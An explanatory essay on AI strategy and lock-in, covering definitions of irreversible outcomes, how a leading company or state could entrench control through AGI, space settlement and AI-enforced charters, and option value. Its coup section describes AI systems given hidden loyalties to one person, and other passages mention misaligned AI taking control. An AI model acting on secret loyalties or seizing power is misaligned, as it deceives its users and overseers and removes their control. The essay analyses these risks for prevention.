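# Should AI strategy put preventing irreversible, entrenching outcomes first?

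## What makes an outcome irreversible or entrenching?

Some decisions about advanced artificial intelligence may determine who holds power, which values govern society, or who owns most resources, and do so for so long that nobody later has a real chance to change the outcome. People who think about AI strategy disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent this. Some treat it as one harm among others, which a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh, while others would put preventing it ahead of every other goal.

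Suppose a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, eight months before any rival. It sets the AGI to work on building better AI, and its lead grows. Within a few years the company controls most of the world's industry and sends out probes that claim star systems by getting there first. By the time a rival catches up, there is nothing left to claim. A state could do the same. The eight-month figure is arbitrary, but the rest of the scenario draws on Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill. He expects that in a period of explosive AI progress even a small lead could soon become decisive. He also thinks that whoever first holds a star system might keep it indefinitely, if defending one is much easier than attacking it.

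The company's tightening grip is an example of entrenchment, a process by which a holder of power, a rule or a set of values becomes steadily harder to displace. Entrenchment can fail. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. When entrenchment succeeds, the result is lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes for some feature of society.

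### Three kinds of irreversibility

An outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if those who can will not. This definition covers three different situations.

Some outcomes are irreversible because undoing them is physically impossible. Human extinction is the obvious example, since nobody would remain to bring the species back. But an event can be final for one feature of the world and not for another. MacAskill guesses that if people died out and most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not evolve high intelligence and rebuild civilisation while Earth stays habitable. If that didn't happen, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If he is right, extinction would permanently prevent humans from occupying this region, but another civilisation could still do so. These are one philosopher's rough guesses,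 but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

In other cases reversal is possible but would take more resources than anyone is willing to commit. A rival could in principle take a star system from the company, but none will try if the defender can hold out against an attacker with far more resources. This kind of irreversibility can end when reversal becomes easier. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, which new weapons later took away. MacAskill worries that the difficulty of reversal might stop changing once civilisation has invented more or less everything it ever will.

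Other outcomes last because the people in charge could reverse them but prefer not to. The company's directors could hand nine tenths of their star systems to the rest of humanity tomorrow and might barely notice the loss, but they don't want to, and nobody else can make them. MacAskill gives a starker example in which Stalin, in the 1950s, is able to copy his own mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Any majority of those officials could have ended the regime, but none of them would have wanted to.

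This unwillingness matters most for AI strategy, partly because it describes the scenarios that people worry about most, such as a world dictatorship or a single dominant state that uses AGI to enforce its constitution. AGI could also make it more lasting. In the past, rulers died and their successors wanted different things, but AGI could let rulers live very long, design the preferences of new beings and even fix their own. MacAskill observes that a dictator would not need to watch subjects who were designed to approve of the regime. Unwilling rulers can also create the other kinds of irreversibility, by fortifying what they hold or destroying the means of taking it back.

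Asking whether a decision could be reversed later can mislead, because the truthful answer is often yes. The company's charter, for example, might let the board redistribute everything by simple majority. It is more useful to ask whether anyone who will hold the power to reverse the decision is likely to want to.

The weakness in treating unwillingness as permanent is that people change their minds. MacAskill grants that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on their values. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution whose goal its founders could never revise. Their main claim is about what AGI would make feasible, and they discuss only briefly what people would want. Whether unwillingness makes an outcome irreversible is therefore largely a matter of probability, and they define lock-in in terms of probability too.

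### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

By Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards. In particular, far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability after that time.

Suppose five groups, including the company, each start with a 20% chance of controlling most resources a million years from now. Two years after the breakthrough, the company's chance has risen to 96% and the others have 1% each. That is lock-in under this definition, even though the company may not control most resources yet.

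Finnveden and colleagues take these probabilities to be the estimates of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. If anybody's opinion counted, a good forecast would be a lock-in event, because it too reduces uncertainty. Finnveden and colleagues are especially interested in *global value lock-in*, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. It need not last for ever; millions of years would be enough, as long as the effect on the value of humanity's future is substantial.

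Their definition deliberately relies on probabilities rather than on what anybody is *able* to change. They considered and rejected the account in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Applying that account requires saying which beings have which options, and this quickly becomes unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether an AI system that its makers built to dislike a certain reform is able to carry it out. Using probabilities avoids this problem, but they admit that their definition then cannot distinguish a rash ruler who locks in a first guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind.

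MacAskill considers this the best definition available but still finds the word "lock-in" awkward. To most people it suggests a state that no one can leave, which excludes cases where rulers could leave but won't. Defining lock-in as any state of society that will very probably persist has other problems. A loose reading of "persist" includes cases that nobody had in mind, while a strict one excludes a society stuck forever in cycles of boom and bust. This definition would also miss turning points. If either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after someone builds superintelligence, the winner's system of government might later change a great deal, but which country won could still affect how good the far future is likely to be.

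He therefore prefers to speak of *persistent path-dependence*, which requires effects that could easily have failed to occur and that should last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole existence. The effects should also predictably change the expected value of civilisation's future (the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by probability). On this view, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence.

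No sharp line separates the two. Nobody has put a number on "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction, and in the example above it would be arbitrary to say that lock-in happened when the company's chance passed 60% rather than 80%. Stability can also build up in small steps. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can count on only ten years in power, but use them to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and thinks the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He also gives the example of the US Constitution, whose liberal values have, by his count, survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then carry those values forward, the Founding Fathers will have shaped the very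 long run without having had any way to guarantee it.

The later paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, Forethought, 2026) again defines lock-in in terms of states. Under its definition, lock-in happens when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or enters that state's basin of attraction, the range of starting points from which it would drift there anyway. Including the basin covers gradual cases like the ten-year government. But "extremely unlikely" is still a matter of degree, so a rule that forbids lock-in needs a threshold, whereas under a rule that weighs lock-in against other things, more lock-in can count as worse.

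### Permanent does not mean bad

A locked-in outcome isn't necessarily bad under these definitions. Extinction, a permanent dictatorship, a permanent ban on slavery and a constitution that lasts for a million years all narrow the range of possible futures, but hardly anyone would consider them equally good or bad.

Extinction removes every later chance to put things right. A dictatorship is harder to judge because its value depends heavily on the dictator. MacAskill and Assadi think its value could fall almost anywhere between the worst and the best possible. In his own essay, MacAskill is gloomier about the likely result, because he suspects that the sort of person who ends up ruling the world is more prone than average to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy, and because a dictator need never listen to an opposing view.

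A permanent ban on slavery looks like a clear improvement. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that people might well want to make basic human rights predictably secure for a very long time. They add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from eventually winning. Preventing all lock-in may therefore not even be a coherent aim, since a world with nothing locked in remains vulnerable to the worst kind of lock-in.

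The constitution is the hard case to judge, because its effect depends on what it contains and how people can amend it. Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that a good institution would resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. This form of lock-in protects the means of revision, but its designers may mistake the conventions of their own time for permanent truths. MacAskill notes that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't inherit all their parents' views. If so, a society able to design its successors could lose that source of progress even without a tyrant.

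An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is bad by definition, because it means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ord sorts such catastrophes by what they lock in: a world with no humans, a world with no civilisation and no way of rebuilding one, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. People might survive an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi mention a misaligned AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans conserve giant pandas. But many bad lock-ins fall short of existential catastrophe. An arrangement that permanently took 5% off the value of the future would be a huge loss, yet a policy aimed only at preventing existential catastrophe would give it no weight.

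### How much priority?

The modern debate grew out of fears of extinction. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) recounts that nuclear war was the dominant risk during the Cold War, and that philosophers discussed the wider issues under the heading of nuclear ethics. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that utilitarians who care about total welfare should make reducing existential risk, which includes more than extinction, "priority number one, two, three and four". His 2013 paper set out the case at length and used *maxipok*, his rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *The Precipice* described such catastrophes explicitly in terms of lock-in. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gave a chapter to the lock-in of values, and cited historical purges, from the crusade against the Cathars to the Khmer Rouge, as evidence that people in power do try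 to entrench their beliefs. In January 2026 MacAskill and Assadi argued against maxipok, mainly because futures without a catastrophe may still differ greatly in value. They proposed the broader aim of avoiding negative lock-in events and improving whatever lock-ins do occur. They judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction.

That aim leaves open how much anyone should give up for it. Three answers are worth comparing.

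The first is that irreversibility matters only through its effect on expected value. A bad lock-in is terrible because its harm lasts so long, and once the calculation includes all that harm, irreversibility should get no extra weight. MacAskill and Assadi argue in these terms, and would direct effort to any "grand challenge" where the decisions people make could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, whether or not a catastrophe is involved.

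Under weighted priority, preventing lock-in counts extra, but a large enough gain elsewhere can still outweigh it. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain what an ordinary expected-value calculation leaves out. If the extra weight only makes up for harms that people tend to forget, they could include those harms in the calculation instead.

Lexical priority is stricter. Preventing lock-in always comes first, and other goals matter only when options are equally good at preventing it. Read literally, maxipok gives this kind of priority to preventing existential catastrophe. Bostrom did not mean it so strictly. As one reader objected in a reply to *Against Maxipok*, the forum post that accompanied the 2026 paper, he had called it a rule of thumb at best.

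Expected value, weighted priority and lexical priority can rank policies differently. Let *V* be a policy's expected value and *p* the probability that it leads to a bad lock-in. Weighted priority selects the policy with the highest *V* − *wp*, where *w* is the extra penalty for a bad lock-in. Setting *w* to zero gives plain expected value. Lexical priority selects the policy with the lowest *p* and uses *V* only to break ties.

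Now suppose that deploying a powerful AI system today carries a 10% risk of a bad lock-in worth nothing, and otherwise leads to a future worth 100 points. Its expected value is 90. Waiting halves the risk to 5%, but delay makes the good future worth less. With *w* set at 200 for illustration, the verdicts are these:

| Cost of waiting | Expected value of waiting | Expected value alone | Weighted priority | Lexical priority |
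|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 92.15 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10 points | 85.5 | Deploy | Wait | Wait |
| 50 points | 47.5 | Deploy | Deploy | Wait |

When prevention requires little sacrifice, all three views recommend it, so much practical work can go ahead without choosing between them. They diverge as the sacrifice grows. Lexical priority requires accepting any sacrifice, so it would mean giving up 99 of the 100 points for the same five-point cut in risk, or for a far smaller one. This becomes a serious problem once every available option carries some risk of lock-in.

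## How could a first mover make its control of resources permanent?

The company in the opening example started eight months ahead and ended up owning star systems. To get there, it had to gain a lead, turn it into dominance over its rivals, claim resources that nobody could take back, and then remove whatever normally unseats rulers or changes their minds. Critics have found weaknesses in each of these steps.

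### Gaining a lead

The value of a head start depends on the rate of growth. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one a year behind the other. If output doubles every 30 years, as it roughly has in recent history, the leader stays about 2% richer for as long as both keep growing.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AGI would break this pattern. An economy with AGI could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*), and the follower's, one year behind, is 1/(11 − *t*).

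| Years elapsed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The follower is still exactly one year behind at the end, but far more growth now happens in a year. No real economy could follow this formula all the way, since it gives infinite output in year 10. Once the leader hits a physical limit, the follower starts to close the gap. If output can't rise above 10, the follower gets there a year after the leader, and the leader is at least twice as large for less than two years in total. Accelerating growth therefore gives a first mover a short period of great superiority, which it has to use to obtain something more lasting. The acceleration itself is disputed, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

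Leads in AI currently last for months. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shows how soon a capability stops being exclusive. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

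Comparisons between countries give similar figures. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Comparing test scores can make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found Chinese models 6% behind in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. These percentages don't contradict the estimates in months, because a small difference in scores can still take half a year to close. By late November the gap seemed more likely to widen. Ahmed (2026),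 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag might reach nine months, as Chinese labs faced export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

Followers owe much of their speed to the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models, copy techniques that American labs have already proved, and read about promising ideas in blog posts. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13–14 months behind instead of 6–7. A first mover that could hide its work might therefore double its lead without doing better research.

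Leads could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Software can improve without anyone building a factory, so this feedback might start well before the economic one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They estimate that recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power about every six months, and that fully automating AI research could plausibly make that progress three to six times faster. This projection is for full automation. AI systems could write most of a lab's code today without having that effect, because researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run and wait for the results. If self-improvement were already giving the leaders a runaway advantage, the lag should be growing steadily, but the figures above don't clearly show that,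 and even the forecast of nine months comes with other explanations.

Nobody has established how long a lead would have to be to matter. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

### From a lead to dominance

In 2014 Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as having advantages sufficient to "achieve complete world domination". Forethought considers whether a country could gain such an advantage by outgrowing all others, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

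Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If growth accelerated everywhere at once, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought considers this attainable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country can make every essential product alone, but a leader whose economy was doubling every year or faster could soon recover the loss.

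Diffusion is a more serious obstacle. Rivals can copy, buy or take apart technologies that the leader had to discover. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how performance improved with computing time made similar systems much easier for others to build. Physical products would be even harder to keep secret. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, because that is where the workers and machines are. The robots, and the machines they go on to build, would then be in Germany.

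Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to stop this spread, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies. It is unsure whether anyone would do this. The strongest reply is that leaks might stop as AI systems take over research, because fewer people would know anything worth stealing, but the leader would still want to sell what its AI systems invented.

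Sytsma modelled two rival economies to work out when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. His model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI gets used more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware. Copying and obsolescence narrow the gaps. He ran thousands of simulations under different assumptions, with initial advantages lasting from three months to two years. In a little over a fifth of them, the follower tended to catch up. In 39–62%, depending on the length of the initial advantage and how quickly capital could adjust, the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower after 20 years.

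These figures depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a gap in AI quality tends to grow or shrink by itself. Sytsma drew the gap's annual rate of change evenly from a range of −30% to +50%, so about five runs in eight started with a gap that was growing by itself. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The top of the range also depends on a simplifying assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive imitation. If rivals copy better than that, extreme outcomes should be far less common.

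The model is more useful for showing when a response would come too late. Suppose the follower waits until the leader is five times richer, then imposes the strongest controls in the model on the leader's computing power and supply chains. These controls prevent 93% of hundredfold gaps if the leader is pulling ahead by reinvesting its income, but only 12% if self-improvement is driving the gap.

A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world than a country would. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that owned $1 trillion of machinery able to copy itself every month would pass that total in nine months, when it would have $512 trillion. With the eight-month lead in the opening example, it would reach only $256 trillion before a rival arrived. Forethought originally guessed that copying would take a year just after AGI, and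 at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. Forethought has since said that faster copying looks more plausible after a burst of software progress. Even with faster copying, the company would also need to keep its monopoly on the best AI and stop the government from intervening.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this timetable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting organisations to adopt those products. They expect adoption to take decades, because businesses have to reorganise their work around a new technology and caution slows its use where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity did little for factories until their owners redesigned them around it. If AI follows the same course, a six-month lead will disappear long before anyone can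 use it to gain half the world's output.

This is a good reason to doubt that a company would take over the world economy within months. It is a weaker reason to doubt slower dominance, since a few of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps arose without any self-improvement, mostly through years of reinvestment in hardware. It also doesn't rule out a seizure of power, which might require AI in only a few important places.

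In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. One is to make AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. Even the most brutal rulers have needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. If a president replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only the president, nobody would be left to refuse.

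Another route is to give AI systems hidden loyalties. Someone at an AI company could train systems that appear to serve their customers but secretly obey that person. An army might then install these systems without knowing whom the systems really obeyed. If the systems helped design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

The remaining route is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A few people leading an AI project might keep its strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons, break into computer networks or influence officials, while everyone else had to rely on weaker AI.

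The length of a lead matters most for exclusive access, because that opportunity closes when others obtain similar systems. At the current lag between leading models and their imitators, the plotters would have perhaps half a year, or somewhat longer if they kept the systems secret. Loyal military systems depend less on a lead, but they require an army to give AI control over force, which is slow and visible unless a crisis speeds it up. Hidden loyalties don't require open consent, but they could fail if independent inspectors looked for them. Safeguards could make all these routes harder.

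A successful coup would give a small group control of only one country, but it could remove one obstacle to that country outgrowing the rest of the world, which is that its companies would otherwise sell abroad. The group could use its control of the government and economy to block those sales, and it might care more about its share of the world than about the country's wealth.

### Claiming resources

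Even a country with 90% of the world's output might not keep that share. Once there is nothing left to discover, the leader can no longer stay ahead by inventing things, and other countries catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could avoid this by using its temporary advantage to take something its rivals can't copy.

A first mover's best option is to take control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest could increase its output about a billionfold, provided it didn't run short of raw materials. Nobody is using that energy now, so the country wouldn't have to invade anyone to get it. If it took 90% of the solar system's resources while it had 90% of the world's output, rivals that later matched its technology would still have only a ninth as much to work with.

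This explains how settlement could preserve dominance, but not how settlement could create it. A country with 60% of the world's output might end up with only 60% of the solar system. To get much more, it would need a winner-takes-all advantage, such as the ability to occupy the best positions and exclude latecomers. Forethought finds such an advantage plausible but leaves the question open.

Its analysis also sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, which is a large omission. A nuclear-armed state that expected to become permanently insignificant would have strong reason to act while it could still threaten launch sites and factories on Earth. The leader could offer to respect its rivals' territory, but they would have to believe it would keep that promise once they could no longer enforce it. The leader could avoid war only if its rivals failed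 to see what was happening, accepted the offer or were already too weak to resist.

Settling other stars could follow soon. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would provide enough energy to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Someone who captured only 1% of that output would need hours or weeks. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival.

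Whoever reached a star system first might then have the advantage in any war over it. An attacker from another star would have to move its forces across several light years and use huge amounts of energy to speed them up and slow them down. The defender would have a whole star's energy and might have had centuries to prepare. If defence is that much easier, the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely, except for any that their owners chose to sell or give away.

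But attackers have some advantages too. They can choose when and where to strike, and could combine the resources of many systems against one. If they only wanted to destroy their target, they wouldn't need to slow down, and a projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the defender first saw it. A credible threat of destruction might make an owner surrender part of its territory. Nobody has experience of such a war. MacAskill makes defence dominance a condition of his argument, but doesn't claim to have established it.

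If the first group to control resources in space can keep them permanently, how those resources are allocated matters enormously. If the first to arrive can claim them, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins will get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. Even a carefully designed procedure could make a bad distribution permanent, so it would be worth having rules for space before anyone can get there.

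### Removing the causes of later change

Even if no outsider can conquer a territory, it can still change hands from within. Rulers die, their supporters rebel, and their successors want different things. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove each of these sources of change, because an institution could automate the work it now has to entrust to people.

Suppose the company wants its charter to govern its star systems forever. It would first train an AGI to understand the charter and to aim to enforce it. This AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and so preserve far more of what they meant than a written text could. The company would then design its police and military robots to obey the charter, and to consult the AGI whenever the charter's meaning was unclear. It would also store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster could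 destroy them all.

An AGI that has governed for a thousand years will have learned a great deal, and its goals may have shifted in the process. To check, the company could restart a stored copy of the original version, explain the situation and ask whether it approved of what the later systems were doing. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant. Rival powers could use the same method to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it, so a permanent arrangement doesn't necessarily require a single winner.

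Preserving the stored information is the easier part. If each copy of the data independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted, a majority of three copies will be corrupted about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%. More copies reduce the risk further, and the institution can replace any it loses.

But these methods protect only the data. A system can store its goal perfectly and still start applying it differently, because it has to keep learning about a changing world. People's values seem mixed up with their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AGI's are too, new experience could change them without any hardware error. Finnveden and colleagues think changes in the concepts that define a goal are especially difficult to deal with.

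The company's charter might guarantee every person one vote, and a thousand years later people might be able to copy their minds. If someone makes a million copies, the enforcing AGI has to decide whether they have a million votes or one. Either answer might turn the charter into something its founders would have hated. The original AGI can give an opinion only after it learns about mind-copying, and that opinion may depend on who explains the technology and how.

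Finnveden and colleagues propose some ways to limit this problem. The institution could start many copies of the original AGI, present the evidence to them in different orders, and let them discuss the answer. It could reset its working systems to a tested state as often as possible. If an argument kept making its systems disagree or doubt their purpose, the institution could train simpler AI to recognise that argument and keep its other systems from encountering it. At the extreme, it could prohibit philosophy, or halt technological and social change altogether.

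These measures might work, but the stricter ones have drawbacks. Complete technological stagnation is the most reliable way to prevent change from within, but a civilisation that stops inventing things can't keep up with a rival that continues, so a first mover could safely choose it only if it had no serious competitors. It might also stop too early and never acquire the technology to leave the Earth.

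A first mover would also have to control AGI, and nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues believe it would be easier for a dominant institution, because human-level AI would be enough for its purposes and, without competitors, it could use slow and expensive testing methods. If the institution failed anyway, they expect that misaligned AI would probably rule, so ordinary human politics would not return.

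They consider the arguments about storing information and protecting a dominant institution from outside threats solid, but they are less certain that the institution's AI systems would remain faithful, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that stability is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts stagnation. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, and they are more confident that the probability is at least 20%.

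A first mover might try to keep a human ruler in power as well as preserve a charter. Medicine might stop rulers from ageing, or rulers might make digital copies of their minds. It is unclear how much this would change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. This suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons. Ending ageing would matter much more if loyal AI had already removed the danger of a coup.

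A ruler could keep control of the future after death or retirement by designing the next generation, which MacAskill expects to be mostly AI. Parents and companies could unintentionally have a similar effect if they all made beings that shared the moral views of the day. People may also be able to edit their own minds. Someone who chose to always want to obey a particular religious teacher would have no motive to undo the choice. Such choices would be most dangerous if made by people who expected to hold power for a very long time.

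A first mover needn't have all this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example of lock-in escape velocity, a government uses each period in power to secure another that is twice as long. If the first period lasts ten years, the government will have ruled for 10,230 years by the end of the tenth.

Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in every period, the government has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So longer terms aren't enough unless each one also makes the government substantially safer than the last.

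There are reasons to think rulers would at least try to make their control permanent. AGI could compress decades of upheaval into a single year, so rulers might need strong protection just to stay in power for a normal lifetime. Finnveden and colleagues point out that once rulers had set up surveillance, central enforcement and constant checking of AI systems, extending that protection for much longer might take few additional resources.

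### Doubts about permanence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history, partly because it might lead to lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he then identified lock-in as one of the least developed parts of his case. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the effects of ageing, population change, natural disasters and a government's limited knowledge of what its people are doing. He is less sure about competition, because however tightly a government controls its own society, another government can still attack it.

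Karnofsky sees several ways competition might end. The first developer of AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress in a few months and take control of the whole Earth. The major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might prove too difficult to attack. The earlier steps depend on these same uncertain claims, so doubts about a decisive lead or about defence in space also apply to permanence, and permanence should not be counted as a separate argument for worrying about first movers.

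If competition continues, the future might still be predictable. The economist Robin Hanson, who criticised Karnofsky on this point, expects a world in which nearly everyone works almost all the time, because populations grow until constant work is the only way to survive. The most ambitious and aggressive beings might then take over most of the galaxy. That outcome could be as hard to escape as one that someone had locked in, even though nobody would have chosen it.

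Karnofsky's other possibility is a world that remains open, perhaps because people deliberately keep it that way. He worries that such a world would be fragile, since it could choose lock-in in any year and might never be able to reverse that choice. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, an open society would have a 63% chance of lock-in within a thousand years. But if it kept reducing that risk, it could stay open indefinitely, by the same arithmetic that would let a dictatorship last indefinitely.

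MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third by the end of this century. He thinks most of the fall would come from things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The figure is his personal judgement, not the output of a model. It is consistent with both a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, with no effect otherwise, and a certainty that it settles a third of what is now uncertain.

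## When is keeping options open worth more than the choice that looks best now?

If decisions made this century could settle much of the future, an obvious response is to put off the irreversible ones until people know more. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this is worth doing. They were writing about wild land, but the reasoning applies to any irreversible choice, provided its results are uncertain and people could learn more before making it.

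### The now-or-never mistake

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop land when development would be permanent and its consequences were uncertain. Under a simple cost-benefit analysis, which compares building now with never building, the owner should build if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. But an owner who builds now gives up the chance to decide next year whether to build, when they may know how valuable the untouched land is.

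Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, is that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for holding back from an irreversible choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) point out in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that delay can be the best choice even when waiting has drawbacks.

Suppose several governments are considering a treaty that would permanently divide the solar system's resources among them. They think there is a 60% chance that the division will work well, which would be worth 100 points, and a 40% chance that it will entrench a bad distribution of power, which would be worth −100. Signing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 points, and never signing is worth 0. If those are the only two options, signing is better.

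The governments could instead wait ten years, which would lose them 10 points. This covers everything lost through delay, including any lives that the extra resources would have saved. If research will by then have shown for certain whether the division would work, the governments can sign if it would and refuse if it wouldn't. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points, 30 more than signing now. The now-or-never analysis had the right value for signing, but made this irreversible choice look much better than it was by comparing it with 0 when the best alternative was worth 50.

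Research is rarely that good. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever case is true. It will correctly favour signing 48% of the time and wrongly favour it 8% of the time. Governments that follow its advice can expect 48 − 8 − 10 = 30 points, which still beats signing now.

If the research is only 60% accurate, the same calculation gives 36 − 16 − 10 = 10, and the governments should sign now. Even after an unfavourable report, a good and a bad result would be equally likely, so the governments would lose nothing on average by ignoring it. Research this weak therefore has no value to them, and they would give up 10 points to get it.

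### Quasi-option value

The gain from learning during a delay is called quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as

QOV = *V*ˡ(0) − *V*ᵖ(0).

The zero means that the decision-maker doesn't act in the first period. *V*ˡ(0) is the value of waiting if they expect to learn before deciding, and *V*ᵖ(0) is the value of waiting if they can postpone the decision but expect no new information.

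In the treaty example, *V*ᵖ(0) is 10. Without new information the governments would wait, sign anyway for an expected 20 points, and lose 10 through the delay. With perfect information *V*ˡ(0) is 50, so the quasi-option value is 40. It falls quickly as the research gets worse:

| Accuracy of the research | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 40 | Wait |
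| 80% | 30 | 20 | Wait |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | Equal |
| 65% | 15 | 5 | Sign now |
| 60% | 10 | 0 | Sign now |

The 65% row shows that a positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting. The governments would learn something useful, but not enough to make up for the delay. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net present value of acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, which is what the chance to act later would be worth without any learning. Here signing is worth 20 and the simple option value is 10, so waiting is better only if the quasi-option value is above 10.

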